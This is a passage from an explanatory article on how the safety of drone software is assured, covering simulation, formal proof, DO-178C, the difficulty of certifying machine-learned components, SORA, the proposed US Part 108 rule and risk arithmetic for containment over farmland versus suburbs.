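A thousand computers, each simulating flight at ten times real speed, would complete 3 million hours in less than two weeks. The simulations could include engine failures, storms and near-collisions that no one would stage with a real aircraft. But the results apply to the simulated aircraft, so 3 million hours of flying the borrowed model might not have shown how the T005's software would behave on the T005 itself.

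The people who build a simulation model often designed the aircraft themselves or rely on its designers' documents, so a condition the designers overlooked is likely to be missing from the model too. Patchett and colleagues recommend running simple models through a wide range of situations first, then examining the difficult situations in detail. They think regulators are unlikely ever to certify an unmanned aircraft on simulated evidence alone, but they expect simulation to show test crews where to look for problems.

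Unlike testing, formal proof covers every case within its assumptions. The most popular form is model checking, in which software explores every possible execution of a program and checks each against a requirement written in logic. A dozen alarms that can each be on or off have 4,096 combinations, and a model checker could confirm that none of them leads the aircraft to choose a return flight without a known position. Patchett and colleagues describe isolating an aircraft's decision-making software and proving that its choices match a pilot's at a basic level.

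A proof is only as good as the requirement and the model of the world it relies on. Engineers could have proved that Watchkeeper's computer followed its touchdown rule, because it did, and still missed the flaw. Trying to prove that the computer never lowers the nose in flight would have exposed the flaw, provided that the model allowed for a laser that reflects off cloud. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. That favours a small, separate fallback program over one built into the main autopilot.

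For airliners, regulators mostly accept evidence about how developers worked. The aviation software standard DO-178C has five levels, from E (failure has no effect on safety) to A (failure could be catastrophic). Higher levels require more reviews, more independent checks and more thorough tests. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with 20 conditions needs at least 21 tests, and these would not reveal a condition that the specification had left out.

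The standard links level A to catastrophic failures, but meeting its requirements does not demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Another standard, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing for the most critical industrial software but notes that extremely high reliability will be very difficult to demonstrate this way. The best argument for level A is the good record of airliner software built this way, which Bayesian methods can use as prior evidence. Developers of a cheap delivery aircraft who skip the process cannot use that record as evidence for their own software.

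### Why learned software fits badly

Each of these methods relies on something that learned software lacks. Reviewers working to DO-178C trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, but no particular line of a neural network makes it recognise a child on the landing site. Testers measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but many networks carry out the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph can exercise all of the code. A proof needs a precise requirement, and nobody can define "a person" as a pattern of pixels. Retraining may change millions of numbers in the network, which makes it hard to argue that any of the earlier evidence still applies.

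In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found no broadly accepted way to determine how often machine-learning components fail, and no agreed way to show that they meet an assurance level. They mention one group that claimed to have calculated failure rates for an aviation system but withheld key parts of its method from the public.

Fenn and colleagues therefore consider arrangements that depend less on the learned part. Traditionally, the main function meets level A and its backup only level C. With a learned main function, designers could reverse the levels, so that the strongest evidence covers the backup. But this arrangement relies on the main function to detect its own failure and hand over to the backup, and they see little evidence that learned functions can do so. The alternative is a separate monitor, as in runtime assurance, but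 they warn that simple range checks may not be enough for it.

A safety case brings all this evidence together in one argument. For a fallback action, it might claim that the aircraft always reaches clear ground after a motor failure, and support the claim with fault injection, a proof of the decision logic and wind limits from flight tests. Writing it forces engineers to state their assumptions, so critics can challenge them. It can also mislead, because its writers usually want permission to fly. And it may not cover every flight. The operator at White Waltham had a safety case that required geofencing, but it did not apply to the T005 tests.

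### What regulators accept

European regulators do not ask most operators for close to 3 million hours. Operators whose flights go beyond the simplest category commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. JARUS published version 2.5 in 2024, and the European Union's aviation safety agency adopted it in 2025.

The operator first scores the risk to people on the ground, using the aircraft's size and speed and the number of people below. Measures that limit harm, such as a parachute, can reduce the score. A second score covers the risk of meeting crewed aircraft. The two scores together determine which of six levels applies to the flight, and higher levels require stronger evidence about the aircraft, its maintenance and its crew. At the lowest levels, the operator can often simply declare that it meets a requirement.

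SORA also takes account of the land next to the flying area. If a town borders the fields, the operator needs better evidence that a failing aircraft will not enter the town. SORA therefore allows fairly unreliable aircraft where they can do little damage, but depends heavily on their staying there.

Part 108, the American rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, is still unfinished. Under the existing rules, most commercial operators need an individual waiver for such flights, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025 and had 16 months by law to issue the final version. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the final text went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 but was not made public. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it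 was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline.

The proposal would cover aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds (600 kilograms), including their load. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, they would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would instead test their aircraft against industry-agreed standards and set operating limits for them. This could break an impasse that Patchett and colleagues described in 2015, when designers were waiting for clear rules before building anything, while regulators wanted to examine a finished aircraft before writing rules. The strength of the evidence would depend on the standards, including how many hours of testing they require and which faults the tests must cover.

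Like SORA, the proposal bases permission on how many people are below. It would allow flights at or below 400 feet (122 metres), set five categories of population density and ban flying over large open-air gatherings, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Perkins Coie's *FAA Proposes New Rule to Normalize Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* explains that lower-risk flights over less populated areas would need only a permit, while others would need an operating certificate. Operators would also have to report losses of control. If the FAA published those reports along with total flying hours, anyone could calculate accident rates, which BEYOND's flight total does not provide.

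### Can limiting the harm replace proof of reliability?

Afman and colleagues' "safe-to-crash" aircraft rest on the idea that a crash can be safe, and the arithmetic supports this over empty land. Suppose an aircraft crashes once in 1,000 hours, each crash kills anyone within a patch of 10 square metres, and everybody is outdoors.

| | Farmland | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 5 | 2,000 |
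| Expected deaths per crash | 0.00005 | 0.02 |
| Hours per death at one crash in 1,000 hours | 20 million | 50,000 |
| Hours per crash needed to match the farmland risk | 1,000 | 400,000 |
| Failure-free hours needed to show it | 3,000 | 1.2 million |

Keeping the aircraft over farmland reduces the flight time needed for proof from 1.2 million hours to 3,000, which a small company could fly in a few months.

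This saving depends on containment, which can also fail. If the suburb borders the farmland and one crash in 100 happens in the suburb, those stray crashes kill someone every 5 million hours, four times as often as all the crashes on the farmland. For the stray crashes to add no more risk than the farmland crashes do, at most one failing aircraft in 400 can leave the farmland. By the 3/*N* rule, showing this takes 1,200 failures with no escapes.

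An operator can stage 1,200 failures, whereas waiting for that many to occur would take 1.2 million hours. But the staged failures have to include ones that disable the containment system. Tests that only stopped motors would have missed the problems at both Salisbury Plain and White Waltham. On Salisbury Plain, the navigation fault the AAIB describes also disabled the geofence. At White Waltham, the geofence was missing from the start and the first termination command had no effect.

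Limiting harm on the ground, for example by flying over empty fields, also does little for people in other aircraft. Part 108 as proposed would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to unmanned ones. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened public comments on this in January 2026, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

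Supporters of containment are right that regulators should care about preventing deaths rather than about reliability for its own sake. For a survey aircraft over farmland, well-tested containment is better evidence of safety than a reliability figure nobody can check. The argument is weak for home deliveries, because the customers live where a crash does the most harm. A delivery operator needs a much more reliable aircraft, a landing gentle enough to hurt nobody, or both.

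An operator that greatly expands its fleet also needs stronger evidence than it started with, even though each flight is no more dangerous. With the farmland figures, ten aircraft flying eight hours a day would kill someone about once in 700 years, while 10,000 would kill about three people every two years.
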